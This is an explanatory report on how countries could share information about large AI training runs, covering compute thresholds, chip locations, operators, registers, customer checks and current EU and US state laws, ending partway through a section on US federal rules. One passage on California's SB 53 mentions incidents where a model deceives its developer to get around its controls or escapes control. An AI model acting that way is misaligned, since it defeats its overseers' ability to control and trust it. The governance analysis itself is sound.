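# Sharing information about large AI training runs between countries, and the incentives of the countries that host the computers

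## What is a large training run, and which countries have a hand in one?

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During the run, computers pass large amounts of text, images or other data through that structure and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve the model's output. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a chatbot user's question, is called inference.

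Many of the same chips can be used for both training and inference, but location matters more for inference. Users of a chatbot or a voice assistant notice delay, so companies prefer to run inference on chips near those users. For training, a developer, meaning the organisation that trains the model, can send its data to a distant country, have the run done there and retrieve the result. A large run can therefore take place under a different government from the developer's own.

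Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that governments can oversee AI more effectively through computing hardware than through data or algorithms, because people can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, while a large training run often needs thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre with a heavy supply of electricity. They added that some specialised models perform impressively with far less computing, so a government that watches only the large sites will miss them.

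### From operations to chips to megawatts

The size of a training run is usually measured by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. These are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers that have a decimal part. People often confuse FLOP with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the A100, a chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2020. Its top speed is 312 trillion FLOP per second, so one chip running at that speed for a week would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The total for a week-long run at that speed is this figure multiplied by the number of chips.

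Two totals come up often, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, because the European Union and the United States have used them as legal thresholds. What they mean in hardware is a matter of arithmetic, given some assumptions. Take Nvidia's H100, a chip of 2023, and assume a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, of which the run puts 40% to use, for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Each chip then performs:

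10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Dividing 10²⁶ by that gives about 32,000 chips. The assumed power draw is 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the rest of the server, the network and the cooling.

| Training compute | H100 chips, for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 3,200 | about 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 32,000 | about 45 megawatts |

These figures can change, because a developer with half the chips can do the same run in twice the time, and newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, puts the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents (chips of all makes, converted into H100s by performance) in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports the institute's estimate that this stock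 needs over 10 gigawatts. That is roughly 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, half the figure assumed above, and would lower the larger run's power draw to about 22 megawatts.

By the same estimate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 0.2% of the stock in January 2026, and Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that new capacity was doubling every nine months. So a run of this size takes up a large building but would be hard to notice in a country's total.

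People disagree about which computing counts toward the size of a training run. After the main run, which developers call pre-training, they usually train the model further on narrower material or on human feedback. Heim and Koessler would leave this later training out, partly because it usually added only about 1% to the total for models up to 2024, and partly because many different companies repeat it on the same model. A recital of the EU's AI Act includes it, along with the computing used to make artificial training data. If a developer uses much more than 1% on the later stages, the two rules can give noticeably different sizes for the same run.

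### One run, several governments

Suppose a French company wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. It rents 32,000 chips from an American cloud company, which keeps them in a data centre in Malaysia. None of these details would be unusual.

The French company is the developer. Its staff know what the model is for, what data they use and how much training compute they plan to use. The American company is the operator, which runs the data centre and rents out the computers. It has the customer's name and payment details, and it can tell how many chips the customer used and for how long without needing to know what the customer computed. Heim and Koessler count this as an advantage of training compute as a measure, since an operator can confirm the amount without access to the developer's trade secrets.

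Malaysia is the host state, the country where the data centre stands. Its officials deal with the building, the land and the grid connection. They have no particular reason to know that the tenant is French, or that it is training a model at all, unless some rule obliges the operator to tell them. But Malaysia's legal position is strong, because under the territorial principle a state has jurisdiction over conduct on its own soil. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins describe this as the most enforceable form of jurisdiction, and one that small states have as much as large ones do. A host could, for example, require an audit of the data and the algorithms before a run begins.

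A home state is the country where a company has its headquarters. This case has two, France for the developer and the United States for the operator. Each can make rules for its company wherever the company works, because international law also recognises jurisdiction by nationality. The standard example is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American law enforcement agencies obtain warrants for data that American companies hold, wherever the data centre is. China's National Intelligence Law may reach abroad in a similar way.

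The United States is also the supplier state, whose law controls the sale of the chips. It can refuse an export licence or attach conditions to it. This power is broad because American companies design most of the world's AI chips, though a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures Nvidia's, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A supplier state learns from export paperwork who is buying the chips and where they are going, but not who will rent them two years later.

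These claims overlap, and having one does not guarantee control. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a government with jurisdiction over a data centre may still be unable to access the data in it or restrict its use. Whether the government can do so depends on its power to enforce, its agreements with the other governments involved and whether the company cooperates.

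Often one company and one country fill all the roles. When Google trains a model on its own chips in its own American data centre, it is both the developer and the operator, and the United States is the host, home and supplier state. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Two groups of researchers have tried to answer parts of the question of how often the roles are split between companies or countries.

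### Where the chips are

In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues, at Oxford and two other universities, took a census of public clouds, which are services that rent computers on demand to any customer. They covered Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. From the companies' websites and customer interfaces, they listed every "cloud region", a cluster of linked data centres named after a nearby city, and noted which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each. They treated the A100 and the H100 as suited to training, and the older V100, from 2017, as good mainly for inference.

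They found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Customers could rent AI chips of some kind in 30 countries, and in 17 the chips included A100s or H100s. (Hong Kong counts separately from mainland China.) Only the United States and the Netherlands had H100s. The United Arab Emirates had three regions but no AI chips in any of them, although its government already had an industrial policy for securing AI computing.

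American export controls, which kept the H100 out of China, partly explain the concentration, but they cannot explain why so many other countries had mostly old chips. The ten experts the researchers interviewed offered other reasons. New chips may reach American data centres first. Building a few very large sites is also more economical than building many medium-sized ones. Developers elsewhere could send their training work to the United States without much loss of performance, so growing demand abroad did not necessarily lead to new data centres there.

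The same researchers, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, repeated the exercise in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), adding three European cloud companies. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the main results.

| | October 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies covered | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| of which in the United States | 22 | 26 |
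| of which in China | 27 | 22 |
| of which in the European Union | 11 | 27 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| Countries with chips suited to training | 17 | 24 |

The columns are not strictly comparable. Some of the European increase must come from counting European companies. The list of qualifying chips has probably changed too, since Argentina, Chile and Peru counted as hosts in 2023, but Brazil was the only South American host left by 2025.

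A more serious problem for anyone interested in large runs is that the census records which types of chip are present but not how many. The cloud companies treat the numbers as highly confidential, and none of the interviewees would or could supply them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, now keeps its own count using an automated version of the method. It puts a location in its top class if customers can rent even one type of chip suited to training there. Finding suitable chips in 24 countries is therefore far from showing that someone could rent 32,000 of them at once in each country.

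The census also undercounts, because it leaves out private clusters, which a company builds for itself or for one large customer. Meta trained its early Llama models on such clusters. The 2023 census also omitted Google's own AI chips. A country could therefore host a very large run without appearing in the census.

Epoch AI has estimated quantities from customs records and production data. It estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The remaining share, roughly 18% of 15 million H100-equivalents, is 2.7 million. That is enough for more than eighty simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, if the chips were in large enough groups and used for nothing else.

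### Who runs the data centres

A data centre's location identifies the host state, but finding the operator's home state requires knowing who runs the building. Richardson and colleagues collected this information for data-centre projects outside the United States. They searched 193 countries using an AI search tool with a standard question, then checked the results by hand against news articles, government announcements and industry reports. Their list, which ends in the third quarter of 2024, has 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided the cloud service in it.

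| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% |
| From the host country itself | 10% | 11% |
| From another foreign country | 12% | negligible |
| Not known | 53% | 36% |

American companies run fairly few of the projects, but those are the expensive ones. Their share of the value rises to 56% among projects that the sources described as being for AI.

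Richardson and colleagues then combined this with an estimate from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives 76%, their rough figure for the share of world computing over which the American government could claim jurisdiction, based on either where the computers are or who operates them.

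The figure is a rough estimate, as the researchers acknowledge. It uses money as a proxy for computing capacity, although construction costs differ between countries. It counts planned projects alongside finished ones, and Chinese projects are probably under-reported. Identifying the unknown operators could change the American share considerably, since that share is about 75% of the value among projects with a known operator. The researchers' standard question also asked about "sovereign compute projects", which may have favoured government-backed schemes over ordinary commercial data centres, a possible bias they do not discuss.

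In the 2025 Oxford census, American companies ran 87 of the 132 cloud regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Only 26 of the 132 are in the United States, so American companies must run at least 61 of the 106 elsewhere. Three of the nine companies in the census are American, which limits what one can conclude, but the census and the previous source both suggest that a country with AI data centres often has an American company operating them.

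Neither study covers the customers, and the lists of models that researchers publish do not supply the missing information either. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), for example, assigns each model to the country of the organisation that made it, so it would count the French model in the invented case under France and would not record Malaysia's involvement.

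### What the host can add

Even if France already obliges its developer to report the run, Malaysia can provide a second record to check against the developer's own account. French officials cannot walk into a data centre in Malaysia, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that when a state tries to apply its laws to computers abroad, enforcement is difficult and other states may contest it. Malaysia can ask the operator how many chips the customer rented and for how long. If the developer declared 10²⁵ FLOP and the operator billed it for 32,000 H100s over 90 days, the two records differ by a factor of about ten. There may be an innocent reason, such as inference on the same chips, but without the operator's record nobody would notice the discrepancy.

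A home state's rules also apply only to companies based there. A developer from a country without such rules can rent the same chips in Malaysia, and so can a newly registered subsidiary whose real owner is elsewhere. In those cases, the operator may be the only party besides the developer with any record of the run, and the host is the government best placed to demand that record.

The United States could often obtain that record without the host's help, by ordering an American operator to produce it. Other governments need the host's cooperation more, because the United States has no general duty to share what it learns this way. Washington can use this method only where there is an American operator, and Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. If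 the developer's home state makes no inquiries about a model trained in such a data centre, other governments must rely mostly on what the host tells them and on any conditions the supplier state attached to the chips.

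## What could countries report to each other about training runs?

A host state can pass on only what somebody has told it about a training run. Researchers have proposed four arrangements for collecting this information and sharing it:

- Developers file entries in national registers, and governments exchange the entries.
- Operators check who their customers are and report some of them to a government.
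- An international body keeps one register of AI chips or of training runs.
- Two rival governments notify each other directly.

Most of this work dates from 2023 and 2024 and began as advice to individual governments, especially the US government, about what information to collect domestically. Sharing that information with other countries usually takes up only a few paragraphs. Proposals from 2025 give international bodies a larger role.

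### National registers

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed that each government keep a confidential register of the largest models that generate content such as text or images. They wanted the threshold for registration set slightly above GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI had recently released. Developers would have to describe a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model or the data files. Using an unregistered model would be illegal, which would give customers a reason to ask for proof of registration. They did not propose that governments exchange entries.

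McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked the idea out in detail, with Hadfield as a co-author. A developer would have to register any model that met one of these conditions:

- training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- at least 10¹⁴ tokens of training data (a token is a small unit of data, such as a word or part of a word);
- at least 10¹² parameters active while the model runs;
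- training compute of at least 10²³ FLOP, if the data came mainly from a high-risk field such as biological weapons or cyber-attacks, or if the model has proved able to make work in such a field easier.

The entry would be due before the developer gave the public access to the model, and the developer would have to confirm or correct it twice a year. These are the main fields:

| Subject | In the entry | Left out or optional |
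|---|---|---|
| Company | Name, registration number, address, contacts | Owners, parent company, major customers |
| Model size | Total and active parameters, the total to within 10% | |
| Training compute | Total FLOP, including later training, to within 10% | |
| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5%; broad types, such as text or images | Sources, copyright status |
| Design | General type, number and types of layers | Exact configuration |
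| Hardware | Speed of the computers; whether the developer rents them, and from whom | Location, detailed equipment lists |
| Safety | Results of tests the developer has run, security measures, monitoring after release | Any compulsory test |

Only approved national government officials could read the entries. The public could only look up whether a model was on the register.

McKernon and colleagues considered an earlier deadline, like the one for American drug companies, which must register a new drug before clinical trials begin. They decided against it for now because a developer cannot give final figures or test results that early, and because many experimental models never reach the public. They accept that a model can do harm before release, for instance if somebody steals it, and think governments should eventually learn about models during development.

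This form would be of limited use to other governments. The French company in the invented case would file its entry after the run had ended, and would never file if it kept the model for internal use. The entry would name the American cloud company but would not show that the computers were in Malaysia. A company must also register where it releases a model to the public, so Malaysia would receive an entry because Malaysians could use the model, whether or not the run took place there.

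McKernon and colleagues suggest that countries adopt common standards and mutual recognition, under which one country accepts an entry in another country's register as if it were its own. This would save developers paperwork but would not necessarily send any information across a border. Malaysian officials, for example, could accept a French entry without seeing its details. McKernon and colleagues also urge governments to develop ways of sharing what they collect, but they don't specify which parts of an entry foreign officials could read.

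*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes national rules requiring companies to get approval before a very large training run and to report on their use of computing. Auditors would visit the data centres. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor the national systems, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with civilian nuclear programmes. The aim is to assure each government that nobody is carrying out unsafe or secret runs on its territory. This would suit a host country better than a register of released models, because the host would hear about a run before it began.

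### Reports from operators

An operator also hears about a run early, because the developer has to rent the computers first. Laws against money laundering already require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the United States impose a similar duty on companies that rent out AI computers.

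The full check would apply to customers above a compute threshold, with a suggested level of about that of GPT-4. Customers usually negotiate orders of this size with a sales team, so the operator would normally know about them in advance. For less predictable customers, the operator would count chip-hours and set warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. It would cut off access for any customer who reached the threshold without having passed the check.

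The operator's file might contain:

- the company's name, address, tax number, proof of incorporation, directors and board members;
- the full name, date and place of birth, nationality and home address of key staff and of beneficial owners, meaning people who control the company or own at least 25% of it;
- an outline of what the computing is for, and details of anyone to whom the customer sublets it;
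- changes in use, such as a pattern that looks like training when the customer had announced inference.

The operator would keep most of this information. The US Department of Commerce would receive reports only on customers who matched a "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim list possible grounds, including a sanctions listing, strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more computing than the leading models normally need. The department might therefore receive no report on a French company with known owners and an unremarkable order, even if the order was for 10²⁶ FLOP.

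*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggested that American operators could report a customer based in an allied country to that country's government, on condition that the government shared some information with the United States. Allied countries might object on privacy grounds if the operators had to report foreign customers directly to the US government. In the invented case, the American company would report its French customer to the French government, which would pass an agreed part of the report to the United States. Malaysia would learn nothing this way, though it could write its own reporting rule for data centres on its soil.

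Both papers propose an intergovernmental body to spread such rules, modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989. The FATF issues 40 recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, which its members write into their own laws. It also publishes a list of countries whose safeguards are inadequate. A similar body for AI could lead Malaysia to require customer checks itself.

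But the FATF mainly sets standards. Countries exchange information about suspected money laundering largely through a separate network, the Egmont Group, which links 166 national financial intelligence units. Copying only the FATF would therefore give many countries similar records without getting them to share those records. Egan and Heim also want the new body to help countries share information. So do Heim and colleagues, but they leave the details to further research.

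### One international register

National registers leave a gap wherever a country doesn't keep one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes instead that countries that produce AI chips track every chip through the supply chain, so that nobody could secretly collect a large number and declare only some of them. This would in effect require an international directory of chip owners. Heim and colleagues mention a similar registry, to which companies would have to report each sale or transfer of an advanced chip. Chips would therefore be registered long before anyone knows what they will compute.

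A directory of this kind does not record training runs. Shavit proposes that inspectors learn about runs by examining a sample of the chips, whose built-in software would log occasional traces of their work. The developer would have to account for these traces with a record of the run. Inspectors could then establish how much compute the training used, some facts about the data, and how well the model performs, without the developer disclosing the model or its data. The inspectors could work for a national government or an international body.

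Shavit acknowledged that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find them all. Epoch AI now estimates the stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, so a directory started today would face a much larger backlog of existing chips.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make reporting part of a proposed treaty to limit training. They work at the American Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Their treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval and would be monitored. Governments would also have to find existing chips, partly through compulsory reports,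 and ensure that any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents was in a monitored facility.

These limits would still let a small group carry out a run that needed approval without asking for it. With the assumptions used earlier for the H100, sixteen chips would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, and about five years to reach 10²⁴. The limit on unmonitored chips would therefore make it very hard to break the ban in secret, but for smaller runs that needed approval, the treaty would depend more on honest reports or on other methods of detection.

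An Executive Council would govern the treaty. The United States and China would be its first members, and other states with significant power or leverage over AI could join. So an ordinary host country such as Malaysia would have to report its chips and admit inspectors under rules that other countries could change. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

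### Notices between rivals

Direct notification is the least developed of the four ideas. Shavit mentions that reports of large training runs could serve as a confidence-building measure, a disclosure that reassures a competitor. Two rivals might both prefer to test their models more thoroughly, yet each might hurry because it cannot see whether the other is being careful. His precedent for openness between rivals is the START arms-control treaties, under which Russia admitted American inspectors to its missile sites in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

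Governments would notify each other directly of large training runs, probably before a run starts, because news of a finished run does little to reassure a state that fears a sudden advance. A notice might name the organisation responsible and give the planned dates and approximate training compute. Only the receiving government would read it. Both sides would need to use the same reporting threshold, or one would disclose more than the other.

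A notice system between the United States and China would fit the invented case badly, because the developer is French, the computers are in Malaysia, and only the operator's nationality connects the run with either side. If each government reported only the runs on its own territory, a company could avoid notification by renting computers in a third country. The two governments could agree to include what their companies do abroad, but that would still leave out a French developer using a Malaysian operator. Scher and colleagues doubt that an agreement limited to the two powers would last, even if both kept to it. They expect the next closest developer elsewhere would catch up, likely within a couple of years.

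### The same run on three forms

The following table uses invented facts to show what the first three arrangements might record about the French company's run. The fields in the first two columns follow the proposals, while those in the third are a guess at the minimum needed to track every chip.

| | Entry in a national register | Operator's customer file | Entry in a directory of chip owners |
|---|---|---|---|
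| Developer | French company, with registration number | French company, with directors and main owners | – |
| Operator | American cloud company | American cloud company | American cloud company, as owner |
| Location | – | – | Malaysia |
| Chips | Total speed of 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 32,000 H100s for 90 days (69 million chip-hours) | 32,000 H100s |
| Training compute | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | About 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at most 2.5 × 10²⁶ | – |
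| Data | 30 trillion tokens of text and images | – | – |
| Model | 550 billion active parameters; test results | – | – |
| Purpose | General-purpose assistant | Training a language model | – |
| Time of record | Before public release | Before the run | At purchase of the chips |
| Readers | French officials | The operator; American officials if the customer is high-risk | International body |

Billing records show how long a customer had the chips but not how hard it used them, so the operator has to assume a speed. It assumes top speed the whole time for its upper figure and 40% of top speed for its lower one.

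The national register is the only record that describes the model, but it doesn't list the computers' location in Malaysia, which appears only in the directory. All three records share only the operator's name, which makes them hard to match when the operator is a large cloud company with many customers and data centres. Adding the run's dates and host country to the register would make this much easier.

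Records may differ even when everyone reports honestly. Egan and Heim note that trial runs and other development work can bring a customer's total use to two to four times the compute of the final training run. If the French company declared 10²⁶ FLOP and the operator's file showed 3 × 10²⁶, officials would have little reason for suspicion, but a tenfold difference would be harder to explain this way.

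The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would prohibit the French company's training run, which would be a hundred times larger than the treaty allows, so the company would have nothing to register.

### Secrets

Developers have good commercial reasons to dislike such reports. McKernon and colleagues point out that a detailed description of a model's design could help a competitor copy it, and that a list of data sources could expose the developer to lawsuits. Some details would also be useful to criminals or hostile states. A data centre's address could help a saboteur, and test results might reveal that a model is good at helping with weapons.

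Governments that promise confidentiality can still lose secrets. McKernon and colleagues cite the theft of 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management by a hacking group based in China, which was discovered in 2015. They also mention a nun and two pacifists who got into a site that held 100 tons of enriched uranium and stayed for several hours. Each additional government that holds a copy of an entry adds another place from which somebody can steal it.

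Exchanging reports between countries adds the risk that the receiving government will misuse them, and a foreign developer might reasonably worry about who would see its report. Heim and colleagues note that Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services on request, and that in 2022 the American government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 customer accounts.

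One reply is to give different readers access to different parts of the entry. The IAEA does this with its database of nuclear material, where most of the information is open only to authorised staff and member states. The register that McKernon and colleagues propose has two levels of access, one for the public and one for approved domestic officials. An exchange between countries would need a third level for foreign officials, which could include the developer, the operator, the host country, the dates and the training compute, but not the test results or the model's design.

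The figures can also be less precise. A 10% margin is precise enough for a national register, but a foreign government may need only the nearest power of ten. Rounded figures would still reveal a tenfold gap between a developer's declaration and an operator's bill. Locations can be less precise too, because the security argument for omitting them applies much more to a data centre's address than to its country. If a form gave only the country, other governments would know whom to ask, and a saboteur would learn little of use.

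Customer files are harder to share than register entries, because they contain dates of birth and home addresses. The European Court of Justice has struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data from the European Union to the United States. Operators could avoid part of this problem by passing on only the company's name and the amount of computing.

These measures offer reasonable protection against competitors and criminals, but less against a rival state that is entitled to read the report. That state would learn from even a rough notice that a run of a certain size was about to begin, which could be what its military planners wanted to know. Secrecy is therefore a much stronger objection to notices between the United States and China than to an exchange between France and Malaysia.

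### Why training compute decides who must report

The proposals differ widely in how much training compute triggers a duty. The last column of this table gives the number of H100s needed to do that much computation in 90 days, under the same assumptions as before.

| Training compute | Consequence | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring (Scher and colleagues) | about 3 |
| 10²³ FLOP | Registration, for high-risk fields (McKernon and colleagues) | about 32 |
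| 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition (Scher and colleagues) | about 320 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Registration (McKernon and colleagues) | about 32,000 |

Countries could use training compute to decide which models must be reported. It is only a rough guide to capability, but a developer can estimate it before the run and an operator can confirm it from its own records. Dangerous capabilities would be the ideal basis for reporting, but they can't be tested before a model exists, and McKernon and colleagues judged the tests available in 2024 inadequate even for finished models. A high compute threshold would also spare most customers, since Egan and Heim expect nearly all of them to use either far less than the threshold or clearly more.

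The main weakness is that developers keep finding ways to achieve the same result with less computing. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight to nine months. Over three years, that is between 4 and 4.5 halvings:

10²⁶ ÷ 2⁴ ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

10²⁶ ÷ 2⁴·⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If this pace continued, a developer could match a model that had needed 10²⁶ FLOP three years earlier while staying far below the reporting threshold. Even now, a model trained with relatively little compute can be strong. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and they count it among the models near the frontier, the most advanced level of the time.

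The leading developers use more computing each year, so a fixed threshold also produces a growing number of reports. Egan and Heim want regular reviews, which could lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient or raise it if society learns to cope with more capable models. This is harder when countries exchange reports, because their thresholds may differ. If France lowers its threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP and Malaysia stays at 10²⁶, a run between the two may be legally missing from the Malaysian register.

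Computing after pre-training is another problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on pre-training but warns that substantial danger will probably come from later training or from running existing models. Later training can change a model a lot with relatively little computing. For example, it turned GPT-3, which could only continue a piece of text, into the conversational ChatGPT.

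McKernon and colleagues count later training in their total, but they would require a developer to submit a full new entry only if a version exceeded its predecessors by about 20% in size, data, training compute or a tested capability. If later training added 15% to the compute and made the model much better at cyber-attacks, the developer might have to report only the new version's name, unless a reliable test detected the improvement. Their total excludes the computing that a finished model uses at inference.

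The later training may also take place in another country. A company can download a model that someone else has published and train it further in a Malaysian data centre. Malaysia would then see a small run, although the resulting model might be as capable as one that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

These faults matter more for a ban than for a duty to report. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls limits on large runs an imprecise way to reduce risk. If a threshold is too low, a ban stops harmless research, while a reporting rule gives the developer some extra paperwork. Governments can therefore set a lower threshold for reports than for bans and add other triggers, as McKernon and colleagues do for high-risk fields.

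A public threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. When American banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split theirs into smaller ones. A developer could do the same by training a model for about three weeks on 32,000 H100s in each of four countries, moving the unfinished model from one to the next. Each operator would record about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the 10²⁶ threshold and too little for even the 50% warning. Heim and colleagues recommend that operators also look at the speed of the computers a customer has rented, since 32,000 H100s stand out even in a short rental. But somebody would have to compare the records from all four countries, including those below the threshold, to discover that the four rentals belonged to one run.

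## What do governments collect today, and how much of it crosses a border?

Officials would need to compare records of training runs to connect four rentals in four countries. Few governments have such records, because most of the laws and agreements in force cover models or incidents.

A run report describes a training run that is planned or under way, including who is running it, where, on how many chips and between which dates. A model report describes the resulting model, for example what it can do and how the developer tested it. An incident report describes an event, such as the theft of a model or a model acting outside its developer's control.

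A model report, like a register of released models, tends to come too late for a host state. An incident report arrives only if something goes wrong and somebody notices. A government would therefore need a run report to learn about a run that is going well.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) comes closest to requiring developers to report training runs. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. According to a recital, developers can know before training ends that they will cross the threshold because they reserve their computers well ahead.

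The French company in the invented case plans to use 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days. At a steady pace, it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on the ninth day. Even if it could claim not to have known before then that it would, its notice would be due by day 23, with more than two months of training left. Because it planned the run in advance, the deadline would probably be earlier.

The notice must show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means reporting the training compute. The developer must also keep technical documentation and hand it over on request. An annex lists what the documentation must contain, including the training compute, training time, number of parameters and energy used, but not the country where the computers are located. The Commission could therefore know about the French run while it was under way without knowing that it was taking place in Malaysia.

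The duty to notify the Commission applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company or its computers are. An American company training in Texas has to notify the Commission if it plans to sell the model in Europe. Because the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, a company that trains a model in France but keeps it off the European market generally does not have to notify. The notice is a by-product of product regulation, so it misses the secret or purely internal runs that would worry other governments most.

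Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, sets deadlines for the first report. A developer has two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

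Authorities in the EU's 27 member states can also ask a developer for its technical documentation, so one set of papers can serve all of them. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets. Article 78 of the Act allows the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the Union if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The Act does not require such exchanges, so the Commission has no duty to tell Malaysia anything, even if it discovers that the run is there.

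The AI Act puts no comparable duty on data centre operators. But the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive (2023) requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power to report such things as energy and water use to a European database every year. If the French company had rented its chips in Finland, the data centre would be in that database, since the run needs about 45 megawatts. The operator would not have to name the customer or explain what the computers were doing.

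### The American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a higher threshold and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later training. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. A company counts as a developer once it starts such a run, but it does not have to notify the state when it does.

The developer must provide information mostly about its models. It must publish a report when it releases a new one, and a large developer must also publish its general approach to catastrophic risk. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. Those summaries could cover an unreleased model that the EU's market-based rules might miss, but they describe the model's risks and not the computation that produced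 it.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the law, these incidents include some harmful thefts of models and losses of control. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

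California's Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and national security. The law does not list foreign governments as recipients, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Other countries can read what developers publish and, from 2027, an annual summary that conceals the companies' identities.

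New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows the Californian law in most respects but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. They must also register with the state from November 2026, as WXXI News (2026) reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*. Illinois legislators addressed the same subject in SB 315.

A US state has limited power to share any of this abroad. The Constitution forbids states from making treaties and requires the consent of Congress for their agreements with foreign powers. States do sign informal memoranda with other countries, so California and Japan, for example, could probably arrange to share general lessons about incidents. A standing exchange of confidential reports about frontier developers would be much harder to defend without the federal government's support.

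### The federal rules that disappeared

For a little over a year, the US government had a policy of collecting reports on the training runs themselves. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, told the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold was 10²³ FLOP if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, how they protected it from intruders, who owned and held the finished parameters, and how the model had performed in safety tests.

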